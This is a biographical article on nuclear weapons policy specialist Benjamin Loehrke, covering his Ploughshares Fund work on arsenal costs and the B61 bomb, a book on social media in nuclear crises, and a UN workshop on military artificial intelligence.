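# Benjamin Loehrke: a career in nuclear weapons policy and its turn toward artificial intelligence

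## From the Ploughshares Fund to the Stanley Center

Benjamin Loehrke is a specialist in nuclear weapons policy and the senior program officer for nuclear weapons at the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a foundation that works on international security. Loehrke studied political science and public policy, and spent the first documented years in the field arguing about the size and cost of the US nuclear arsenal. Loehrke comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because of later work on a 2017 conference about social media and nuclear crises, the book that followed it, and a United Nations workshop on military AI. This work relates to an old worry among nuclear strategists that leaders short of time and reliable information might start a war neither side wanted, which applies directly to technology that changes how fast leaders must decide or what they can see.

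### Two states that fear a first strike

Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that two hostile states each keep 100 nuclear missiles in underground silos, and each knows where the other's silos are. Every missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it hits. The state that strikes first can launch 67 missiles and hit every enemy silo with two warheads. Each silo then has a 4 percent chance of surviving, so the victim can expect to have about four missiles left, while the attacker still has 33. This is dangerous even if neither government wants war, because in a crisis each can see that striking first is better than striking second, and knows that the other sees it too.

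If each state also keeps a few missile submarines hidden at sea, a first strike no longer disarms the victim, because the submarines survive and can retaliate. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. When both states have it, neither has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis, a condition called crisis stability.

The submarines are useful only if someone can establish that an attack has happened and get an order to the crews. The people, sensors, links and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. A state that doubts its forces or its NC3 would survive may plan to launch on warning instead, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This lets it use the missiles before they can be destroyed, but a false alarm could start a war, with only minutes to catch the mistake.

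Arms control covers the agreements or practices by which states limit weapons or make their use less likely. In the example, a treaty allowing only one warhead per missile would weaken the case for striking first, even without submarines. A state that fired all 100 missiles could expect to destroy 80 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its enemy with 20. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which has since expired, limited total numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, and that a cap of 800 on all launchers, deployed or stored, kept either side from quickly bringing stored ones into service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits such treaties with allowing the two countries to make enormous cuts to their Cold War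 arsenals.

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Its main instrument is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. According to the Ploughshares Fund's *New Generation of Arms Control*, the treaty aims to keep new states from acquiring the bomb, helps states without nuclear weapons use nuclear technology peacefully, and calls on nuclear-armed states to work toward disarmament.

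The organizers of a Global Insights discussion on proliferation said artificial intelligence, advanced sensors and precision-strike weapons are now reshaping deterrence. In the two-state example, sensors and software good enough to track submarines would restore the advantage of striking first.

### Posts and employers

Loehrke has a bachelor's degree in political science from Indiana University and a master's in public policy from the University of Maryland, according to the Stanley Center. The earliest dated record of Loehrke's professional work is the Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2010* (2010), which lists Loehrke as a research associate. By the fund's *Annual Report 2011* (2011), Loehrke was a senior policy analyst, and still held that title in January 2014. The report of the 2017 conference lists Loehrke as program officer for nuclear policy at the Stanley Foundation, which later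 renamed itself the Stanley Center. Loehrke therefore moved to the foundation between early 2014 and that conference, but the public record does not give a more exact date. Loehrke's title later became program officer for nuclear weapons, according to an earlier Stanley Center staff page, and then senior program officer.

The two employers spend their money differently. Sally Lilienthal founded the Ploughshares Fund in San Francisco in 1981 as a public foundation, which raises the money it gives away. The 2011 report lists $6,873,340 in grants and $306,793 in the fund's own operational activities. The operational activities included lobbying directly for New START and assembling a coalition of more than fifty organizations to press the Senate to ratify it. The Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2012* (2012) divides its spending into start-up grants for new ideas, campaigns aimed at a short-term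 policy goal, and long-term support for established experts. One campaign grant of $60,000 went to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, which was fighting a plant in South Carolina meant to turn plutonium into reactor fuel.

By budget, Ploughshares was a grantmaker with a small advocacy operation, but its leaders gave the advocacy more weight. In the Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2013* (2013), the board chair, Mary Lloyd Estrin, wrote that "we're no longer simply funding others to do the work." Joseph Cirincione, the fund's president in Loehrke's time, stressed the coordination of funders and advocacy groups in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Joseph Cirincione* (2023). Loehrke worked mainly on the advocacy side. An earlier Stanley Center biography describes his job at Ploughshares as designing advocacy strategy and coordinating networks of experts who worked to prevent the spread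 of nuclear weapons and shrink arsenals.

The Stanley Center chiefly convenes meetings and commissions papers. Its staff bring together officials, experts and others from different countries, hoping that states will adopt the resulting ideas. A program officer designs and runs the projects in one field, which involves choosing a problem, deciding whom to invite, finding authors for background papers, and turning the discussion into something that people who were not there can use. The center says Loehrke "designs, organizes, and implements all aspects" of its nuclear work. Its current staff page lists only two people with nuclear weapons in their titles, Loehrke and an associate program officer, Luisa Kenausis.

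Much of this work produces few signed publications. For example, the acknowledgments in the Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon* (2025) thank "Ben Loehrke of the Stanley Foundation", using the organization's old name, for a constructive and thorough peer review. They show that other specialists trust Loehrke's judgment of a manuscript, but not what Loehrke thought of its argument. Loehrke's views are easier to trace in the Ploughshares years, when Loehrke wrote and spoke publicly for a cause.

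### What the arsenal costs

In September 2011 the Ploughshares Fund estimated that the United States would spend about $700 billion on nuclear weapons and related programs over the next ten years. The government published no comparable total. Congress was then looking for more than $1.2 trillion in savings, and on October 11 Representative Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the estimate when he and 64 colleagues asked the committee in charge to cut nuclear spending. Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, responded with a figure hundreds of billions of dollars lower. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) attributed the difference to a lack of agreement on how to count the spending.

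The Ploughshares Fund explained its method in an unsigned reply to critics, *A Credible Number, A Needed Debate*. Its staff took the most comprehensive estimate they could find of what the Defense Department spent on nuclear weapons in fiscal year 2008, at least $22.5 billion, and increased it with inflation to get $259.7 billion for 2012 to 2021. They added part of the Pentagon's planned spending on new submarines, bombers and cruise missiles, and the $88 billion that the Energy Department planned to spend on warheads and the plants that make them. The rest of the total came from related programs such as missile defense and the environmental and health costs of the weapons complex.

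The Obama administration objected, and on November 30 Glenn Kessler's Fact Checker column in the Washington Post gave the estimate two "Pinocchios", its mark for misleading claims. The Washington Examiner's *Washington Post Debunks Nuclear Spending Hyperbole* (2011) called the figure false. A contributor to Time defended the estimate in *If Anything, $700 Billion Underestimates U.S. Nuke Spending in Next Decade*, citing a study by Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, that put "core" costs at about $30 billion a year. The study was not independent of the Ploughshares Fund, which had helped launch Global Zero.

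*What Nuclear Weapons Cost Us*, a later working paper from the Ploughshares Fund, shows where the two sides disagreed. By the fund's account, both accepted $358 billion for the Energy Department's weapons work, missile defense, clean-up and similar items. They differed on the Pentagon's nuclear forces, which the Pentagon put at $125 billion and the fund put at $287 billion after counting overhead, support and the new submarine and bomber. The totals come to $483 billion and $645 billion, and the fund reached its $700 billion by allowing for overruns and for programs not yet in any budget. The official figure that critics quoted, about $214 billion, was the Pentagon's $125 billion plus the Energy Department's $88 billion. More than half of the gap between $214 billion and $700 billion therefore came from disagreement over which items to count as nuclear weapons costs. Missile defense is the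 hardest of these to justify including, since a country could cut its warheads and still want interceptors.

The fund's estimates of the cost of the forces alone have held up better than the official ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that the fund put these direct costs at between $348 billion and $473 billion. The Arms Control Association's *The Trillion (and a Half) Dollar Triad?* (2017) records that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, later projected $348 billion over ten years and then $400 billion for 2017 to 2026. The comparison is loose, because the later decades include more of the spending on replacement submarines, bombers and missiles. The budget office projects about $946 billion for 2025 to 2034, according to Exchange Monitor (2026).

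Loehrke's documented role in this was as a spokesperson. When the Ploughshares Fund issued a lower estimate of $620 billion to $661 billion, its press release, *U.S. on Track to Spend $640 Billion on Nuclear Weapons*, quoted Loehrke arguing that cutting outdated nuclear programs would free money for others "more important for our national security." The fund's published replies name no author, so it is unknown how much of the calculation was Loehrke's own.

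### A bomb and its weight in gold

In *A Golden Mistake*, a short piece published on July 30, 2012, Loehrke (2012) criticized the government's plan to overhaul the B61, an air-dropped bomb that the United States first deployed in the 1960s and still kept in Europe. The projected cost had reached $10 billion, which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists put at roughly $28 million for each of an estimated 400 bombs. Loehrke calculated that each bomb, at about 700 pounds, would cost 1.5 times as much as its weight in gold, priced at $1,619 an ounce. He concluded that the B61 had no place in a modern military strategy and should be put in the queue for dismantlement.

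Two days later Loehrke posted a correction. A reader had noticed that the calculation used ordinary ounces, whereas traders price gold in heavier troy ounces. The gold was actually worth $16.5 million, so the bomb cost $11.5 million more than the gold, not $10 million more. "I made the mistake," Loehrke wrote in the note at the foot of *A Golden Mistake*, before blaming the imperial system of measurement. The error had made the bomb look less expensive relative to gold, so correcting it strengthened the case. The factor of 1.5 stayed in the text, though $28 million is about 1.7 times $16.5 million. Also, $10 billion divided by 400 is $25 million, not $28 million, and Time used $25 million as the unit cost in its own version of the comparison.

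A year later, Loehrke and Demus (2013), in *B61 Bomb to Cost More Than Twice Its Weight in Gold*, compared a cost of $28.9 million per bomb with $12.4 million for its weight in gold. The ratio had grown since the first piece, mostly because the gold had lost a quarter of its value, while the bomb's cost had risen by about 3 percent.

The comparison spread, and Physics Today's *A nuclear bomb worth more than its weight in gold* repeated it alongside the government's defense of the program. Donald Cook, a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, told a hearing that his agency and the Pentagon had studied four options, including one that would have replaced only the radar, power supply and neutron generator. Cook said replacing every aging component at once would save money in the long run because the cheaper options would require a second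 overhaul later. The comparison to gold does not address that argument. A full answer would have had to compare the options over the bomb's remaining life or show that the bomb was not worth keeping at any price. Loehrke held the second view but only asserted it, in a line or two.

Congress sided with the agency and gave the program the full $537 million requested for fiscal year 2014. Loehrke then complained in a Ploughshares Fund press release, *Cash-Strapped Congress Fully Funds B-61 Solid Gold Nuke*, that the bomb "lost its military purpose two decades ago" and that some in Congress would spend endlessly on it although cheaper alternatives existed.

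### Iran, and two biographies

Loehrke also edited *Early Warning*, the fund's morning newsletter on nuclear news. Each issue summarized the latest articles and reports, listed events in Washington, and finished with a lighter item under the heading "Dessert", such as the souvenir patches on sale from the Missile Defense Agency. Iran was a regular subject. *IAEA Report No Game Changer, Shows Incremental Advancement of Iran's Program* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012), published on August 31, 2012, covered a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran was producing enriched uranium faster and had doubled the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, at its Fordow site. The headline's calm reading of these advances suited the fund, which was then paying for a campaign against a military strike on Iran. But the newsletter mostly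 relayed other people's analysis, so it is weak evidence of Loehrke's own position.

That work helps explain a difference between the two biographies of Loehrke that the Stanley Center has published. Both list his areas of expertise as arms control, nonproliferation, nuclear weapons strategy and defense budgeting. The earlier one, from his time as program officer for nuclear policy, also lists Iran's nuclear program. The current one omits Iran and reduces the description of his Ploughshares job to a title, so it no longer mentions his years of advocacy.

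Artificial intelligence is on neither list, even though the Stanley Center has warned in describing its nuclear program that emerging technologies are adding to the danger and that future crises could be "more frequent, faster-paced, and even less manageable." Defense budgeting is on both lists, and Loehrke is clearly still interested in it. In a public post in November 2025, he asked what else a defense acquisition program could do "to set itself up for failure" (Loehrke, 2025).

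## Social media and nuclear crises, 2017 to 2020

In spring 2017 Loehrke discussed whether a tweet could lead to a nuclear war with Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy, and Harold Trinkunas, the deputy director of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where they were meeting. Loehrke described the conversation in a 2020 interview with Jonathan Movroydis, though the acknowledgments in the Hoover Institution's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020) place it in mid-2017. President Donald Trump was trading threats with North Korea on Twitter that year, and a July poll found that 74 percent of Americans were concerned about a full-scale war. Loehrke said scholars had begun studying how leaders think in a crisis late in the Cold War, but most of this work predated social media.

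The three men co-chaired a roundtable on the question in October 2017, at the Stanley Foundation's annual conference in Virginia. The nineteen other participants included psychologists, political scientists and specialists in disinformation. The co-chairs and a rapporteur, Danielle Jablanski, summarized the discussion in the foundation's report *Three Tweets to Midnight*. The other participants did not review or approve it, so its conclusions are those of the co-chairs and Jablanski alone.

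The organizers then commissioned papers, including Slovic and Lin's *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), for a second workshop at Stanford on September 7, 2018. Loehrke said it involved forty experts. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke edited the resulting book, which the Hoover Institution's press published in 2020. Loehrke co-wrote only the last of its ten chapters. At least one contributor disagreed with much of the book's argument.

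### How a tweet could contribute to a war

Loehrke said the organizers came to the first workshop thinking about a single misread tweet and left thinking about the whole information ecosystem, meaning the sources, channels, producers and audiences through which information moves in a society. Publishing has become cheap and fast, but checking a claim still takes time and money, so unchecked claims tend to arrive first. They include disinformation, which people spread to deceive, and misinformation, which people pass on believing it is true. Cold War leaders mostly relied on reports that their intelligence and military services had tried to verify, though these still contained plenty of errors. Leaders today can also read claims on their phones that nobody has checked.

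A crisis makes this harder to manage because stress narrows leaders' attention and leads them to consider fewer options. Loehrke told Movroydis that "a leader's mental bandwidth will be throttled during a crisis" just as outside information pours in. Leaders then rely on fast, intuitive mental shortcuts instead of slow deliberation. Loehrke said such leaders would be more likely to reject information that contradicts their pre-crisis beliefs and to misinterpret an adversary's messages.

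Stress is well known to affect judgment, but there is less evidence that social media make this effect worse. In *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020) acknowledged that few academic studies had tested whether social media encourage heuristic thinking. They also cited research suggesting that people think more slowly when the stakes are high and the matter affects them personally. A nuclear crisis combines high stakes with very little time, so it is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

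Misread messages are easier to document. In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister tweeted a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, apparently in response to a false news story about an Israeli nuclear threat. This shows that a senior official can mistake a fake story for a real threat. But Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis at the time, and nothing came of it.

A false story did more damage in the Persian Gulf in May 2017, when hackers reportedly planted inflammatory statements attributed to the emir of Qatar on the country's official news agency. Qatar denied the statements, but its neighbors responded by cutting diplomatic ties and travel links. It is unclear whether they acted because they believed the statements. Trinkunas told Movroydis that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had used a false narrative to justify their own hostile actions.

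Even a government that deliberately spreads false stories can lose control of them. Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist who contributed to the book, argued that leaders use unverified claims to rally their own public and make their threats look more serious. The same claims alarm the other side, whose leaders must then respond or look weak. Another contributor, Jeffrey Lewis, suggested that officials may come to believe their own side's disinformation and base policy on it. In the interview, Loehrke called this a clever argument but said Lewis had not settled the question.

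Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020), in *Retweets to Midnight*, combine these steps by imagining the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with social media. Amateur analysts might have published satellite pictures of the Soviet missiles four days before President John F. Kennedy announced them. Officers who wanted to invade Cuba might have leaked their plan, and Kennedy might have lost the days he spent deliberating in private. Those days mattered because, according to Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reacted aggressively at first and later came to favor more cautious options. The White House also persuaded the New York Times and the Washington Post to hold the story, which would probably not work now.

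But Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr also thought that a crisis like the Cuban one was less likely to begin today, because satellites would reveal the missiles sooner. The report of the 2017 roundtable gives several examples of public data helping to keep the peace. One participant had used social media posts to estimate the range of a North Korean missile before it landed. Bellingcat, a network of citizen investigators, had exposed falsehoods about the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine and about chemical attacks in Syria. According to the report, this work gave intelligence services little new information but made it harder for leaders to keep secrets, which might make them more cautious about starting a military operation. But Kennedy used secrecy to buy time during the Cuban crisis. Public analysis can expose a lie and also force a leader to respond before thinking, and nobody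 has shown which effect would matter more.

### Thirty minutes, or four

A Russian land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States. A president who wants to launch the American silo-based missiles on warning has only part of that time to decide, less than the thirty minutes or so that Trinkunas mentioned in the interview. Sensors must first detect the launch, and officers must judge whether the warning is real and reach the president. After the president decides, the order must reach the crews and the missiles must leave their silos before the Russian missiles arrive.

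The roundtable's report puts the time for the decision itself at "four minutes or less in some scenarios." If that applies to a half-hour attack, the other steps take at least 26 minutes.

Four minutes is too short for a social media campaign to change a president's mind. According to the report, this is why the information ecosystem would matter most in the early phases of a crisis, or even in the weeks and years before it. When the warning comes, the president already has an opinion about whether the other government is reckless or bluffing. If radar shows a possible attack, a president who has spent weeks reading that the enemy is about to strike is more likely to believe the warning than one who has spent those weeks in steady contact with the enemy's leader.

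This is a plausible account of how influence could work, but the report did not claim to have shown that it does. It said it was unclear under which conditions, if any, such influence would be significant or different from what came before. It suggested studying, for example, how online humiliation affects a leader's emotions and whether an adversary could use disinformation to set off a public demand for war.

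### Whether anyone changes their mind

Ben O'Loughlin, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, attended the roundtable. *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises* (O'Loughlin 2020) argued that people interpret a crisis through long-held stories about their own country and its enemies, and that a stream of posts is unlikely to change those stories. On this view, social media mostly reveal opinions that people already held. O'Loughlin cited Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that contact from political campaigns had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose.

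In *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter*, O'Loughlin had earlier compared the worry about Twitter to the "CNN effect" of the 1990s. Journalists and politicians had feared that live television pictures of suffering would push weak leaders into foreign wars. Researchers largely debunked the idea and found that television crews sometimes arrived weeks after a government had committed troops.

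The 49 experiments are good evidence that campaigns rarely change votes in a general election, but weaker evidence about a sudden foreign crisis, in which many people have no settled opinion. O'Loughlin also described how social media could cause trouble without persuading anyone. Journalists amplify angry posts, and a leader may mistake a small angry minority for the whole public and feel unable to back down. O'Loughlin's objection is therefore strong against the idea that disinformation would turn a peaceful public toward war, but much weaker against the idea that it would mislead a leader about what the public wants. Trinkunas and colleagues called the objection a valuable caution and listed the role of public opinion among the questions that needed more research.

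More recent experiments suggest that AI systems can change people's minds, at least for a while. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

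The effect extended beyond survey answers to donations. In a separate test, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI probably had an advantage because it wrote more and faster, which bears on the 2017 argument about the volume and speed of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

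In two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Kalla co-wrote the analysis of 49 experiments that O'Loughlin relied on.

However, the AI's effect on opinion mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicted that AI would rarely produce large-scale, lasting changes in public opinion, partly because most people will keep consuming little political news. Fading over months would matter little in a crisis that lasts a week. It matters more for the idea that influence builds up over years before a crisis, since someone would have to keep renewing that influence.

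The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from the public. None had an intelligence service, a staff of advisers or responsibility for a war. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, more than three times as long as a president might get to decide on a launch. It is reasonable to infer that a foreign government could use AI to shift public opinion during a crisis if it could get enough people to talk to the AI. The experiments did not test whether a leader would yield to that public, or whether the same methods would work on the leader directly.

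The book's best example of someone deceiving a leader through social media comes from a British election. In 2017 Labour Party officials who disliked the messages favored by their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, bought Facebook advertisements carrying those messages and aimed them at Corbyn, his aides and left-wing activists, who wrongly believed that voters were seeing the same advertisements. Trinkunas told Movroydis that platforms let advertisers target fifty users or fewer, so others could deceive other politicians in the same way. But the officials knew Corbyn well, and they were trying to hide an advertising strategy rather than provoke a war.

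The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to what the roundtable had in mind. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that after India struck Pakistan on May 10, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. Their commentary gives no source for the recording, so this account needs confirmation. They say such material could easily have made the conflict worse, but they identify no official who believed or acted on it. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the day of the strike. At most, the episode suggests that people will circulate false nuclear warnings during a real conflict between nuclear powers.

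### What the editors wanted to change

Loehrke told Movroydis that nuclear policy assumes leaders can interpret information cautiously, deliberate and communicate their way out of a crisis. Cold War history made that "a frightening proposition," he said, and the information ecosystem was not making it easier. In the closing chapter, Loehrke, Trinkunas and Lin make four recommendations.

The broadest suggestion is to change the incentives of social media companies. These companies earn more when people spend longer on their platforms, so they have a reason to show users agreeable content even when it is inaccurate. Because the First Amendment limits how the US government can regulate speech, Trinkunas and colleagues suggested regulating the business model instead, for example by making the sources of posts more transparent. They did not have a detailed plan, and said research was needed to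 find a profitable model that spreads less false information.

They propose more specific ways to lengthen decision time. The United States could drop the requirement to be able to launch on warning, eliminate its silo-based missiles, or put land-based missiles on mobile launchers that are harder to hit. Any of these would let a president wait out an attack and then decide how to retaliate. An adversary that knew this would also have less to gain from a surprise attack. In the interview, Trinkunas favored relying more on submarines.

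The main argument for keeping the silos is that destroying them would take so many warheads. The United States has about 400 silo-based missiles, and at two warheads per silo Russia would need 800, about half of what New START allowed it to deploy. Without the silos, Russia could concentrate on a few submarine and bomber bases and on finding the submarines at sea. Having several kinds of nuclear forces also protects against one of them failing. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr note that strategists considered it stabilizing for both superpowers to have land-based missiles, sea-based missiles and bombers, even though they saw vulnerable silo-based missiles as a temptation to fire first.

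The closing chapter strengthens this objection by warning that artificial intelligence and better sensors could expose submarines and mobile launchers. Dropping launch on warning while keeping the silos avoids most of the problem. Russia would still have to use hundreds of warheads to attack them, and the president would not have to hurry. The drawback is that the United States might lose most of those missiles in an attack, which it could accept as long as enough submarines survived. This change would also help if a faulty radar caused the alarm, so the case for it does not depend on whether social media influence anyone.

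The third recommendation is to require more than one person to order the use of nuclear weapons. The authors cited a proposal by the legal and security scholars Matthew Waxman and Richard Betts that would require the secretary of defense to certify that a president's order to initiate a nuclear strike was valid, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. This would be a useful check on a president who was impulsive or had been misled by an influence campaign. It would help less if the president's closest advisers believed the same falsehoods. It would also be hard to apply to a launch on warning, since three people would have to agree within a few minutes.

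Finally, the authors proposed attaching information assessment teams to senior leaders. Intelligence agencies already check what goes through official channels, but a rumor can now reach a president directly, at the last stage of a decision. The teams would include people trained to recognize influence operations, who could explain where a claim came from and why it was spreading. The authors thought this more practical than trying to protect the whole population, which could look partisan. Leaders could probably use the help, given how poorly participants in the 2026 experiments recognized false claims, but they would have to want it. Lin told Movroydis that leaders also need to pay attention to properly vetted information, or their preferences will shape what the bureaucracy gathers for them.

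## The United Nations workshop on military AI, 2019 to 2020

In August 2019 the Stanley Center, the Stimson Center and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held a two-day workshop on military AI at UN headquarters in New York, with funding from the Swiss government. They commissioned papers from American, Chinese and Russian specialists. The UN office published the papers and a summary of the discussion as *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* on June 3, 2020.

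The participants came from governments, universities, research institutions and industry, including multinational companies. The organizers wanted technology firms there because private companies and universities develop most AI for civilian purposes, and armed forces adapt it later. Diplomats meeting alone would not have known what the technology could do or how to test it.

### The foreword and the summary

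Loehrke signed the foreword with Brian Finlay, the president of the Stimson Center, and Chris King, a senior political affairs officer at the UN office. They wrote that AI could improve people's health and well-being, but that some military uses could threaten peace by making conflicts faster, raising safety concerns or loosening "human control over the means of war." They hoped the collection would start fuller discussions among governments, companies and researchers. They did not call for a treaty, a ban or any specific restriction. The foreword is weak evidence of what Loehrke would have written alone, because he had two co-signatories, one of whom worked for an office that serves every UN member state.

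Melanie Sisson, a fellow at the Stimson Center, summarized the discussion in the center's *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. Sisson did not attribute opinions to individuals, so none can safely be assigned to Loehrke.

The participants also worried about AI that advises commanders, which gets less public attention than autonomous weapons. A commander who cannot follow how a complex system reached its conclusion has to trust it, and is then less likely to notice a mistake. The mistake might be an accident, or an enemy might have caused it by hacking the system or tampering with its training data. Connecting several such systems would make a fault in command and control harder to find. The participants debated whether someone could use AI to corrupt nuclear early warning systems, but did not settle the question.

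They also thought that leaders who feared an enemy's faster decisions might act on an AI system's output too quickly and dismiss information that contradicted it. Loehrke and the other editors of the social media book also worried about rushed leaders. But the teams they proposed would check information from outside official channels, and a faulty military AI system's errors would arrive through official channels.

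The participants worried less about lone attackers than about governments, because a lone attacker could not use AI on a large scale. Governments racing each other might waste money, frighten their rivals and deploy systems before testing them properly. Sisson also recorded benefits, such as better intelligence, less harm to civilians and fewer soldiers in dangerous jobs, and cautioned against alarmism.

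Some participants doubted that existing international law could cover every military use of AI. They generally agreed that governments would need several approaches, including self-regulation, openness about new capabilities and agreements between states. They suggested shared testing procedures, a common vocabulary, better training for officials and engineers, and a place for companies on the committees that review new weapons. These measures would help a government that already wanted to be careful, but would do little to restrain one that thought it was falling behind its rivals.

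### American, Chinese and Russian papers

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security in Washington wrote the US paper. The Chinese paper carries only the name of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental organization in Beijing. However, Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist who introduced the collection, attributed it to Wu Jinhuai. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, wrote the third.

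In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Scharre described AI as the effort to build machines that can do useful cognitive tasks, and compared it to electricity. Because such a general technology has no single military purpose, Scharre thought governments should worry about particular uses. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) defined AI more broadly, to include the theories and methods for simulating and extending human intelligence. The paper distinguished existing AI from hypothetical systems that match or exceed people, and quoted Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who wanted to discuss only the AI that exists. Kozyulin considered military AI an improvement to known weapons, so governments could adapt arms control measures they already use.

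Scharre expected the largest changes in how armies process information and command their forces, with people and machines working together. The Chinese authors emphasized speed more. They thought people would be too slow to fight in cyberspace or over radio frequencies, and that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms could lead to "flash wars" between autonomous systems. They also expected AI to predict the outcomes of wars more accurately. Spindel inferred that states might then fight less often, because they would avoid wars they expected to lose. But a reliable prediction of victory could also encourage the stronger side to attack.

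Kozyulin wrote that the Russian General Staff had planned for about 30 percent of the country's military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025, and that the manufacturer Kalashnikov was building drones that could find and attack targets by themselves. He also expected fleets of unmanned vessels to search the oceans for submarines.

Scharre's main fear was that military AI would work in tests and fail in war. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. No army can practice in real wars on that scale. Scharre also described AI systems as able to do only the tasks for which people had programmed or trained them, a description that general-purpose language models have since made out of date. Militaries still lack real-world data, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic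 Stability*, Horowitz (2026) pointed out that developers would still have to train a system for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated ones.

Keeping a person in charge does not remove the danger. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was malfunctioning. Scharre worried that a future officer would trust a more complex system too much to question it. In 2003, people supervising the highly automated American Patriot air defense system failed to stop it from shooting down friendly aircraft. In an experiment simulating a fire, participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after being told it was broken.

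Spindel's introduction credits all three authors with seeing promise in AI for nuclear early warning, which overstates their agreement. Scharre thought accurate warning would be stabilizing but said there was too little data on surprise attacks to learn what one looks like. The Chinese authors did not discuss nuclear early warning.

Scharre illustrated the risk of speed with a faulty trading program at Knight Capital that lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a war this way, so armed forces would have to build limits into their own systems. Kozyulin feared that leaders would hand decisions to machines without choosing to, because letting a machine assess threats can look like a technical upgrade as the time to assess them shrinks. He also warned that countries falling behind in AI might turn to more dangerous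 weapons, and cited Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to attack coastal cities with a warhead of up to 100 megatons.

Scharre thought states could not control AI as a whole but might limit some uses. Verification would be difficult because software is harder to inspect than ships or missiles. He therefore relied mostly on better testing and human control, which armed forces have their own reasons to want. But he also expected competition to make them test less thoroughly, and his paper has no strong answer to that problem.

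The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called urgently for a legal framework but mostly listed questions it would have to address, such as who is responsible when an AI weapon breaks the law and how a commander can tell that an attack is imminent. The association doubted that the major powers would agree to limit algorithms as the United States and the Soviet Union had limited weapons. It favored self-restraint and cooperation led by the UN.

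Kozyulin made the most specific proposal. Under the Vienna Document, participating states exchange data on their main conventional weapons and their plans to deploy them. Kozyulin suggested adding unmanned land, air and sea weapons, with demonstrations of new types and advance notice of some activities. This could reduce surprise, but because of the problem Scharre raised about software, a government would learn how many drones its neighbor had and not what they could do autonomously.

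### Could AI find hidden nuclear forces?

Only one passage in the closing chapter that Loehrke co-wrote for the social media book, a warning about submarines and mobile launchers, discusses how AI could directly affect nuclear forces. Trinkunas and colleagues cited a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation and did no technical analysis of their own.

A machine-learning system could search recordings from many underwater sensors for the faint sound pattern of a particular submarine amid louder ocean noise, then combine the results with other data to estimate its position and course. On land, a similar system could search satellite and drone images for mobile launchers and track them across images. If it tracked every launcher, an enemy could destroy the forces meant to survive an attack and retaliate.

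The attacker would have to find nearly every submarine. Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of sinking all four is only about 6 percent. Even at 90 percent for each submarine, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. But the chances are probably not independent, because a method that finds one submarine would likely help find the others, so the risk to the whole force could be higher than these figures.

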